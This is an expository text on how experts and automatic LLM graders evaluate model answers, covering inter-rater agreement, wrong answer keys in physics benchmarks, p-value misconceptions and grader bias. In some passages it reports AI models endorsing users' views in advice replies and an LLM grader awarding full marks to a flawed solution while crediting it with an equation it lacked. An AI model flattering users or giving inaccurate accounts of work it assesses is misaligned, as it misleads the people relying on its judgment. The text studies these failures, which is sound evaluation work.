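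Evaluators could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller questions, but not most of it, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Individual physicians might also grade inconsistently, but the data can't settle this because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with a borderline abnormality repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

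### Calibration and adjudication

Before the main grading, evaluators can calibrate the graders by comparing their verdicts on a few answers and clarifying the criteria. The graders then mark another set independently, which shows whether agreement has improved. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) used this approach with seven annotators, who coded answers, attended a workshop on their disagreements and then coded independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with the verdicts of three experts.

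Graders can disagree simply because they interpret a label differently. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), graders could mark an answer "no regression", meaning it had been correct from the start. Some thought the label meant that the answer had not got worse, so the researchers renamed it "already correct".

Graders also disagree when a rubric leaves a standard unstated. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded replies to people in a suicidal crisis. They agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had recognised the crisis. The rubric didn't specify whether a reply had to name the person's distress or could show understanding in other ways. The clinicians' verdicts on individual turns of a conversation were so inconsistent that *DistressBench* doesn't use them to explain why models did worse in longer conversations.

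After grading, a third expert can settle the remaining disputes, or the graders can meet and go through the evidence. *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* (Jones, Barnett and Vagenas, 2025) describes how this worked for the same 95 papers. The team had planned for the lead author to read only the papers on which the two statisticians differed, but the papers proved so long and complicated that she reviewed all of them, then went back to each one to resolve differences between the three reviews. Some disputes needed a general rule. For example, several papers described their study as "cross-sectional" without discussing whether the observations were independent, and the team decided that this didn't count as checking independence.

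Each statistician agreed more with the final verdicts than with the other statistician. The final verdicts drew on both statisticians' reviews, which partly explains the higher agreement and makes it less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

Agreement reached through discussion is not evidence that a rubric is reliable. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes. They agreed only 65% of the time on one question, so they recalibrated and answered it again independently. Agreement rose to 74%, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.60. They then met to resolve the 80 of the 360 decisions on which they still differed.

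The two annotators agreed on 78% of the decisions before the meeting and on all of them afterwards, because the meeting was held to resolve their disagreements. They would have reached full agreement even with a poor rubric, and two other annotators could have settled the same disputes differently. The rise from 65% to 74% is also hard to interpret, since the annotators were judging episodes they had already seen. A fresh set would be a better test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports agreement from before the graders reconciled their verdicts (84%, with a kappa of 0.68) because agreement after reconciliation doesn't show how reliable the grading is.

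Calibration works best on disagreements that come from misunderstanding, and may do little when graders understand each other and still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a calibrated rubric and shared instructions for rating 360 replies about mental health. The ICCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. On one quality, alpha was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. Unlike the HealthBench physicians, they differed consistently, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach to treatment, and these approaches led to different marks, so averaging the marks would produce a score that none of the psychiatrists would defend.

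### Reliable and still wrong

All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether different graders, or the same grader on another day, would give the same marks. They don't measure validity, which is whether the marks measure what they are supposed to measure. Any two graders would agree almost perfectly on the checklist item "contains the words 'null hypothesis'", but a reply could contain those words and get the idea completely wrong. Replacing "explains the p-value correctly" with this item will raise kappa but make the score less valid.

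Poor agreement limits how accurate graders can be. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and two graders split on it, one of them must be wrong, so two statisticians who split on 20% of replies must have an average error rate of at least 10%. High agreement, however, does not guarantee accuracy. If both statisticians believe that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the drug does nothing, they can accept the same false replies and reject the same true ones, and still have a kappa of 1.

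## Unsettled questions and expert mistakes

An expert's verdict can serve as a standard when it comes with a reason that other people can check. For example, a statistician might reject the claim that p = 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that a drug does nothing. The claim is wrong because the calculation starts by assuming that the drug does nothing, not because she rejects it. She can show the error to anyone who doubts her. Someone who can't follow the reason can still rely on her record, if she has usually been right about questions with a known answer. A degree or job title is only indirect evidence of a sound reason or a good record.

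### What trained readers notice

Experts should at least notice things that other readers miss. *What Users Cannot See* tested this with replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model wrote some replies without a role and others as a close friend or a therapist. Among other things, graders looked for endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster's account of events or judgement of someone else. For example, someone might write, "My sister forgot my birthday. She obviously doesn't care about me." The reply "That must have hurt" offers comfort, while "You're right, she doesn't care" endorses a guess about the sister.

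Two graders with clinical training and 94 American adults looked for the same nine behaviours, three of each kind in the table below. About three adults marked each reply, and the majority decided. The table covers only cases where the two trained graders agreed with each other:

| Kind of behaviour | Both trained graders found it: adults did too | Both found it absent: adults did too |
|---|---|---|
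| Comforting the writer | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another way to see the situation | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the writer's view | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The adults rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend's contained more endorsement. A company that looked only at users' ratings would not have noticed the extra endorsement.

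The trained graders had trouble with endorsement too, with a kappa of only 0.40. The adults' average marks matched the trained graders' average marks about as well, at 0.41, though averaging raises that figure. So training seems to help most in the clear cases. The study also didn't measure how such replies affect people. Agreeing with someone whose complaint is fair may be the right response, so the trained graders could establish that a reply endorsed the writer's view but not that it would do harm.

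### Sixty-seven questions about superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, usually only at very low temperatures. In 1986, researchers discovered the first of the cuprates, copper-based ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures than anything known before, and physicists still don't agree on why.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could guide a newcomer through this literature. A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles. The team gathered the papers that these reviews cite and added 28 recent ones. A language model then classified 1,726 of the 3,279 papers as experimental.

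Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could search the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, worked from the 1,726 papers, as did a custom system that could also retrieve figures. Nine of the specialists then graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written which. Each took some of the questions and gave 2 for good, 1 for acceptable or 0 for bad on four criteria:

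| Criterion | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Balance | gives more than one viewpoint where physicists disagree |
| Completeness | leaves out no known experimental facts |
| Succinctness | is brief and clear, without repetition |
| Evidence | rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them |

NotebookLM did best on completeness, evidence and balance, and was slightly ahead on succinctness. The next table gives the p-values for its lead over each of the others.

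| NotebookLM against | Balance | Completeness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.011 | <0.000001 |
| Gemini | 0.00002 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | <0.000001 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that systems answer better from a selected set of papers than from the open web. The custom system's results don't fit this conclusion well. It had the same papers as NotebookLM, but on completeness it didn't differ clearly from any of the four web systems (p-values from 0.14 to 0.62). On evidence, NotebookLM's lead over the custom system was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, which suggests that the custom system scored below all three.

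Guo and colleagues also gave NotebookLM special instructions to assume a reader with a physics doctorate, prefer experimental results, and summarise the major points of view. These instructions may explain much of NotebookLM's lead in balance.

The specialists' comments are more informative than the marks. All six systems could answer a numerical question about the chemical composition at which a particular electronic change occurs in one cuprate. They did worse when an answer required connecting or weighing many papers.

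One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would switch from one phase to another at absolute zero. The specialists listed ten kinds of evidence, and the best answer covered only a few of them. NotebookLM had the other relevant papers but didn't use them. Those papers never mention quantum critical points, though a physicist would know that they bear on the question.

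Another question concerned how electrons pair up in a superconductor. S-wave pairing is about equally strong in every direction, while d-wave pairing varies in strength with direction and vanishes in some. Most of the evidence from cuprates favours d-wave pairing. NotebookLM cited early evidence of s-wave pairing in one group of cuprates but left out later work that had overturned it, although that work was also among its papers. Looking up the citation would not reveal the omission, because the old paper does make the claim. The same answer cited neutron-scattering results that none of its references mention.

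The web systems often relied on popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated a theorist's speculation as if the field had accepted it. Their tone was just as authoritative when a claim had weak support, so a student would have no warning.

These systems are now two years old. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested newer models on quantum field theory and reported that conceptual errors were still the main failing of weak models but had become uncommon in strong ones. Its problems had definite answers, however, so the result is little evidence of how well the same models would assess a disputed literature. Testing that would require another round of grading by the few people who know the field well enough, and Guo and colleagues concede that their method doesn't scale to new models.

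### Accuracy without an agreed answer

Nobody can mark an answer to "Why do cuprates superconduct?" against a key. But a reply to that question makes many claims, and an expert can check most of them:

| Claim in an invented reply | What the expert checks |
|---|---|
| "One team found a peak in the heat capacity at a certain composition." | Whether the paper reports this |
| "Some early experiments pointed to s-wave pairing." | Whether later experiments overturned them |
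| "Most specialists favour magnetic fluctuations." | Recent reviews, or a survey of specialists |
| "Magnetic fluctuations hold the electron pairs together." | Nothing available settles this yet |

In such a field, an accurate answer correctly describes both the experiments and the state of the debate. A model that presents the last claim as established fact makes an error even if physicists later prove it, because the evidence doesn't yet establish it.

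The specialists thought that NotebookLM sometimes put too much emphasis on competing viewpoints. An answer that gives an abandoned theory as much space as a current one misleads the reader. Deciding how much space each view deserves takes judgement, and the people best able to judge have usually worked on one of the theories themselves. For example, a physicist who has spent 20 years on magnetic fluctuations may not notice that an answer omits the main rival theory.

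The panel in the superconductivity study tried to write questions that covered its members' different perspectives. But Guo and colleagues don't report how often the graders agreed, so we can't tell whether the marks for balance depended on who gave them. An evaluator could find out by asking each grader which theory they prefer and comparing the marks across those groups.

### Counting papers to find a consensus

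Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what physicists believe without relying on a panel. For *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, they collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year, or about 18,000. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was given 25 examples that specialists had prepared, then scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 to 5. It gave 5,446 papers a score above zero for at least one mechanism.

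The results fit physicists' understanding of the field's history. The early papers mostly favour the conventional explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind the electrons into pairs. After the discovery of the cuprates, support splits among several rival explanations, with magnetic fluctuations prominent among them.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable by taking 50 random papers, rewording the prompts and abstracts, changing the randomness of the output, and swapping in other OpenAI models. The overall pattern held, and the choice of model made the most difference. But only about 30% of the full collection supported any mechanism, so the sample may have included only about 15 papers that did. Stable scores can also be wrong, since different prompts and models can produce the same mistake.

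A measure of consensus also depends on whose opinion counts. In a second version, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each score by the paper's number of citations and by a factor that favours recent techniques. This factor is the average of e<sup>−0.05*a*</sup> over the techniques in the paper, where *a* is a technique's age in years. A method from 1986 therefore counts for about 14% as much as a new one, and a paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100.

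These weights shifted support in the papers on elemental superconductors, such as lead, away from crystal vibrations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of weighting can reveal new interpretations as they emerge. But the weights could just as well be misleading, because vibrations are the textbook explanation for these metals.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it, and that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect scientific truth. They also say that full consensus was hard to reach even among themselves. Their map could help an evaluator check a claim such as "most specialists favour magnetic fluctuations", but it can't show which mechanism is right.

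### Six false statements about p = 0.01

Statistics has settled what a p-value is, and people who teach the subject still get it wrong. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, described an experiment with p = 0.01 to students and staff in psychology at six German universities and asked which of six statements followed from it. None of them did. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give the share of each group that accepted each statement:

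| Statement | Students | Staff who didn't teach statistics | Staff who taught statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have disproved the null hypothesis. | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true. | 32% | 26% | 17% |
| You have proved your own hypothesis. | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| You can deduce the probability that your own hypothesis is true. | 59% | 33% | 33% |
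| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong. | 68% | 67% | 73% |
| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant. | 41% | 49% | 37% |
| *Rejected all six* | *0 of 44* | *4 of 39* | *6 of 30* |

The teachers did worst on the fifth statement. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis is wrong only if that hypothesis is true, so the statement implies that the researcher knows how likely the null hypothesis is, which a p-value can't show. The second and fourth statements are nearly the same claim. If the researcher's hypothesis is that the null is false, the two probabilities add up to 1. Yet twice as many teachers accepted the fourth statement as the second. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspect wishful thinking, because researchers want to know the probability of their own hypothesis.

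As for the sixth statement, if the true effect equals the observed effect, a repeat study with the same sample size would be significant at the 5% level only about three times in four.

The instructions warned that none of the statements might be correct, which makes it less likely that people were misled by the usual expectation that a test includes at least one true statement. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe an Israeli study in which students who had just read an article about these mistakes were offered "none of the statements is correct" as an option, and only 13% chose it.

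The question itself contains an error. It describes two groups of 20 people and a test with 18 degrees of freedom, but the number depends on group size and should be 38 here. None of the six statements depends on this number, and the people who wrote and reused the question presumably knew how to calculate it.

The teachers in this study were psychologists, but statisticians also make mistakes with p-values. In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), McShane and Gal report that statisticians tend to treat evidence differently depending on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls. They had found the same habit in 2016 among researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields.

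Researchers answered the same questions about cancer patients and two drugs that McShane later put to language models, which showed similar threshold thinking. The researchers were much more likely to choose the answer scored as correct when p was below 0.05, even on the question that asked only which group had lived longer on average. The threshold still affected their answers, but less, when the question asked which drug to recommend to doctors instead of which drug gave a patient the better chance. McShane and colleagues add that statisticians made these errors somewhat less often than the other researchers.

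The answers marked as correct are open to some dispute. When the statistician Andrew Gelman posted the 2017 paper on his blog, one reader objected that nobody can sensibly choose a drug without knowing its price and side effects. Another replied that the question asked only about the chance of recovery, and the first reader conceded the point.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers a study in which only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), Gelman and Carlin say that even authors in a top statistics journal are often confused about p-values. They blame a habit of demanding more certainty than the data can supply.

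An evaluator who wants to know whether models understand p-values therefore can't just hire people who teach statistics. If graders are as likely as the German teachers to accept the fifth statement, most would pass a model's answer that contains it. Before grading starts, a short test that mixes some true statements in with false ones would help, as would asking graders to write down a reason for each verdict.

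### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also make mistakes when they write the reference answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could supply from their areas, with definite answers that nobody had published. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The 50 problems cover topics including fluid flow, black holes and the electronic structure of materials, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of them.

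Five AI agents tried each problem once with web access and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first, Astra seemed to have gotten several more problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they had corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each problem turned out to be right.

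Even the one remaining failure isn't clear-cut. No agent solved the problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, but the intended solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question.

If the specialists recheck a solution only when a strong model disagrees with it, they will miss any mistake that the model also made. Agreement is normally good evidence that an answer is right, because two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their answers, so their calculations may not have been independent of the model's.

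Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found wrong keys on a larger scale. On samples from four physics benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 250 questions on every attempt. Physicists from the relevant subfields reviewed each one:

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
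| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

So the model was at fault in about 5% of its apparent failures. The middle column contains mistakes by the automatic scoring. In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6*P*/18 and the model wrote *P*/(3√6). These are equal, but the scoring program gave the model zero.

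Some questions had no single right answer. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without giving the full equation. Physicists write that equation in two ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

The review of these four benchmarks covered only questions the model had failed, so it has the same weakness as the rechecking in TheoPhysEval. Ansari and colleagues avoided this on two other benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where physicists examined every question in the set they reviewed, including those the model had answered correctly. The score still rose from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark and from 32% to 88% on CritPt, although the later CritPt figure covers 54 questions instead of 70. Checking only failed questions therefore can't be the main reason for the higher scores.

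### Judging work you couldn't have done

A grader who can't solve a problem will find it hard to mark the solution. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often have to work through a long solution in detail before they can spot its logical errors. They may be unable to do this if the model is better at the calculation than they are.

Some checks are much easier than the calculation they test. Few people can find the prime factors of a 20-digit number, but anyone with a calculator that shows enough digits can multiply two proposed factors. A physicist can see whether a formula has the right units, or whether it gives a sensible result in a simple case she already understands. A disagreement also helps, because it shows her where to look. The TheoPhysEval specialists missed their own errors until a model's answer gave them a reason to recheck.

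A grader doesn't need to be better at calculation to find many of the mistakes that strong models still make. Ansari and colleagues looked at the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing after the corrections. One asked for the sum of three numbers that physicists use in particle calculations. The model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. A grader who couldn't derive those numbers could still see that the question asked for their sum, 192.

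In another case, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they land. A good undergraduate could point out that the rule describes all the fragments at a single moment, and these fragments can land at different times.

Experts also judge whether a problem is worth solving. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory, chosen a question about it, and made that question computable. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. They say current agents are poor at finding such problems and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that people find dull.

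These impressions come from experience and conversation, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, and other researchers may have found otherwise. They are consistent with the results of Ansari and colleagues, whose agents didn't fully solve any of the several open problems they tried in theoretical physics and made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics. But physicists only partly agree on what makes a problem interesting, so there is no agreed standard for checking a judgment about taste.

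### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, some checking no longer depends on a grader's ability to follow the argument. Chandra and colleagues mention two famous problems that AI agents have solved, one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and one about percolation, the study of how connected paths form at random. Both solutions come with formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check them.

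The program checks the hundredth page as strictly as the first, and confident writing or a famous name doesn't affect the result. It also rejects any solution that justifies its hardest step only with a phrase such as "by standard arguments", a flaw that referees in the First Proof project found repeatedly. Once the program accepts a proof, mathematicians can rely on it to establish the formal statement, even if they can't follow the proof themselves.

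That statement may not match the original problem, though. For example, seven people at a party can't each shake hands with exactly three others. Suppose a model translates this problem into Lean but leaves out the condition that handshakes are mutual, so A can shake hands with B without B shaking hands with A. Everyone can then sit in a circle and shake hands with the next three people on the left. Lean will accept a proof that this works, and the model will report a wrong answer backed by a valid formal proof.

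The mistake is easy to see in an example with seven people and one missing condition, but a research problem may rest on dozens of definitions, and finding the faulty one requires a person who knows what each is supposed to mean. Lean also lets an author add assumptions, so a careful reader checks the list of everything the proof assumes.

A formal proof also can't show that the mathematics describes the world. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a solution of the equations can break down after a finite time. Water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it at some small scale, and physicists need experiments to find where. Similarly, a proof could establish that a certain model of electrons superconducts, but not that the electrons in a cuprate behave like the model.

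For the blood-pressure trial, Lean could confirm that a result 2.17 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.03 if every assumption holds. It couldn't confirm that the staff gave the right pills to the right patients, and it couldn't check the sentence "so it works" until someone defined exactly what "works" means.

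## Combining expert review with benchmarks and automatic graders

Akyürek and colleagues ran 20 models three times each on PRBench, their finance and law benchmark. With 19,356 criteria, that requires more than a million verdicts, which would take a lawyer over 3,000 hours even at ten seconds each. So professionals wrote the criteria and graded a small sample of answers, and an automatic grader marked the full set.

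A statistician who wants to test models on p-values could divide the work in a similar way:

1. A program scores the questions that have a single right answer, such as the size of a test statistic.
2. Experts write criteria for the open questions and grade a sample of the answers.
3. An automatic grader marks the same sample. If its verdicts are close enough to the experts', it marks the rest.
4. Experts grade a new random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and use the differences to correct the overall score.

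GTBench, for example, reserved its mathematicians for the 11 proofs and used an automatic grader to classify the errors in easier problems. The fourth step is tempting to skip because the grader has already scored every model by then.

### How closely do automatic graders match experts?

To choose a grader for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had three models and two experts grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts. On this measure, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two inexpensive models from 2025, agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The team chose o4-mini because it cost less to run. But all the answers came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well o4-mini grades the other 18 models.

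The overall result was similar for cancer care. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. Three clinicians graded 108 answers. The automatic grader gave the same verdict as a clinician on 80.1% of the criteria, and two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.0%.

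The difference seems to come mainly from the criteria that asked whether an answer invented facts or broke a safety rule, where a mistake could hurt someone. If the audited answers had the same mix of criteria as the whole benchmark, the published figures imply that clinicians agreed with each other about 97% of the time on these criteria, but with the grader only about 89% of the time. On the other criteria, which covered decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current condition, the grader matched the clinicians almost as often as they matched each other, with gaps of 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

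Automatic graders matched experts less well in some other subjects, even with a reference answer. In Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025), *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, graded short anatomy answers against textbook answers. Its kappa with the experts ranged from 0.55 to 0.76, while the two pairs of experts had kappas of 0.75 and 0.89.

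Olympiad proofs are a harder test. For Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, the researchers took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions out of 7. Models then marked them with the correct solution and the marking scheme in front of them. Each model marked every solution 16 times, and its most common mark counted. The table gives results for four of the models:

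| Grader | Weighted kappa with the experts | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.76 | Within 0.1 of the first expert's |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.6 too low |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 1.4 too high |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | 1.8 too high |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 2.2 too high |

None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached a kappa of 0.70, and without the solution and scheme the best reached only 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini's kappa to 0.63 and Qwen's to 0.57 by making the model argue for each possible mark and then judge the arguments, but both scores were still below the experts'. The planted errors are subtle by design, so graders might do better on the mistakes that models make naturally. But a grader that adds two points out of seven to flawed proofs would badly mislead anyone using it to test whether a model can prove things.

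### Exam questions, essays and plots

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared five models with human markers on several kinds of physics work. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each model's quality ranking matched the human ranking.

| Work | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
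| University exam answers, no solution supplied | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook answers, no solution supplied | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same answers, with the correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Essays, no guidance supplied | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Plots of data (three models only) | 0.84 to 0.91 |

The essay result reflects disagreement among the human markers as much as the models' performance. Five experienced markers graded the essays, and the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.05, so there was no agreed order for any grader to match. There were also only 55 sets of essays, so the correlation of 0.09 for the models' average mark is compatible with anything from −0.17 to 0.34.

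Average error would have been a misleading measure of the essay graders. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models five sets of essays with their human marks, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, less than the average difference of 6.8 points between two human markers. But the models still couldn't rank the essays by quality. They had learned that most essays get a mark in the mid-60s, and a marker who gave every essay 66 without reading it would also have a small average error.

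### When the grader trusts the answer

A reference solution helps a grader only if it is correct. Yeadon and colleagues also supplied false solutions, made by simple changes to the correct answer, such as multiplying it by ten. The error in the models' combined mark rose from 8% of the available marks with a correct solution to 32% with a false one. With no solution, it was 13%. On five questions, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. Physicists have found many wrong answer keys in physics benchmarks, so a grader could easily get a false solution by accident.

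Automatic graders can also be too strict, and giving them a correct solution doesn't necessarily help. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The textbook answer is 9.4 yards, though 9.361 is more exact. All five models gave 9.361 zero when they had no solution to compare it with. Supplying correct solutions to the school and textbook questions reduced the cases where all five wrongly gave full marks from 13 to 2, but raised the cases where all five wrongly gave zero from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution may make the models more likely to reject a valid answer that is worded differently.

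A correct final answer can also make a grader miss bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Sun, Yeo and colleagues took maths problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a needed fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models marked the solutions from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

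GPT-5 detected 52% of the flaws, and Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83%. All nine models could solve at least 94% of the original problems themselves, which may partly explain why they missed flaws. A model can work out the answer, see that it matches the one given, and check the steps less closely. Sun and colleagues tested this in open models by replacing the internal signals produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one, and the models often reversed their judgment of the reasoning.

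One deliberately flawed solution concerned a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It used a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he had 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. Models usually caught circular arguments like this one, but often missed deleted steps. A reader can sometimes fill in a missing step, so a lenient grader isn't always wrong, although the instructions were to mark such gaps down. Members of the public noticed 75% of the flaws in a set of easier problems, but did little better than chance on deleted steps.

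The final answer is most likely to mislead an automatic grader when the grader is checking for unsound reasoning behind a right answer. This is a problem for assessing conceptual accuracy, so experts should read some of the answers the grader passed as well as those it failed.

### Counting shared words

Before language models could grade, evaluators often used formulas that compare an answer with a reference text. Nagarkar and colleagues tested several on answers to their 50 statistics questions, which statistics PhD students had helped to mark. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. SBERT and BERTScore compare numbers that represent the texts' meaning. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The researchers also used three small models as graders, giving each the reference solution and the rubric that the human graders had used.

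They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that the measure and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0 therefore means that half the pairs are in the same order, which is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Tau | Pairs in the same order as the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.02 | 51% |
| Perplexity | 0.03 | 51% |
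| SBERT | 0.08 | 54% |
| BLEU | 0.10 | 55% |
| DeepSeek as grader | 0.30 | 65% |
| Mistral as grader | 0.48 | 74% |
| LLaMA as grader | 0.54 | 77% |

Formulas that score answers by word overlap were nearly useless for judging correctness. "The probability is 0.25" and "The probability is 0.05" share almost every word, but at most one can be the right answer to the same question.

The graders were better but scored wrong answers too high. One question was about a gambler who starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. Because the game is fair, the gambler's average money stays at $50, so the chance of reaching $200 must be 50/200, or 25%. One answer used an unsuitable method and got about 5%. DeepSeek gave it 3.5 out of 5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning, and called it mostly correct. DeepSeek was the best of the models at answering the questions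 but the worst of the three graders, so a model that is good at a subject isn't necessarily good at grading it.

### Does the rubric matter more than the grader?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues that cheap models can grade as well as expensive ones, given a good rubric. Six cheaper model configurations answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six graded all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders for 0.2%. Six configurations of stronger models gave nearly the same scores.

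Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Without the detailed criteria, but with the official answer where one existed, the graders agreed about as well as before, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.88 before. Without the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of the available marks. This suggests that the graders' agreement depended mostly on the official answer rather than the detailed criteria.

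No person marked the answers, so the results don't show that the cheap graders were right. Graders can agree because they all make the same mistake, as the five physics models did over 9.361 yards. Lin's graders gave zero to blank answers and 99% on average to the official ones, but those are the easiest cases to grade. A better check would add plausible wrong answers, and right answers with errors inserted into their reasoning.

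In studies where people marked the answers, the choice of grader mattered. Ospanov and colleagues' models all used the same marking scheme, yet their kappas ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. Nagarkar and colleagues' graders also shared one rubric and differed widely. Lin's conclusion probably holds best for exam questions with short, definite answers. It gives little support for using a cheap grader on a long proof, where the grader must follow an argument that may differ from the official one.

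### Correcting the grader's score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about p-values, and an automatic grader passes 84% of the answers. Experts then grade 100 of the answers, chosen at random:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 72 | 13 | 85 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

In the sample, the grader's pass rate is 11 percentage points too high by the experts' standard. The correction assumes that it is about as generous to the other 900 answers:

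corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (experts' rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

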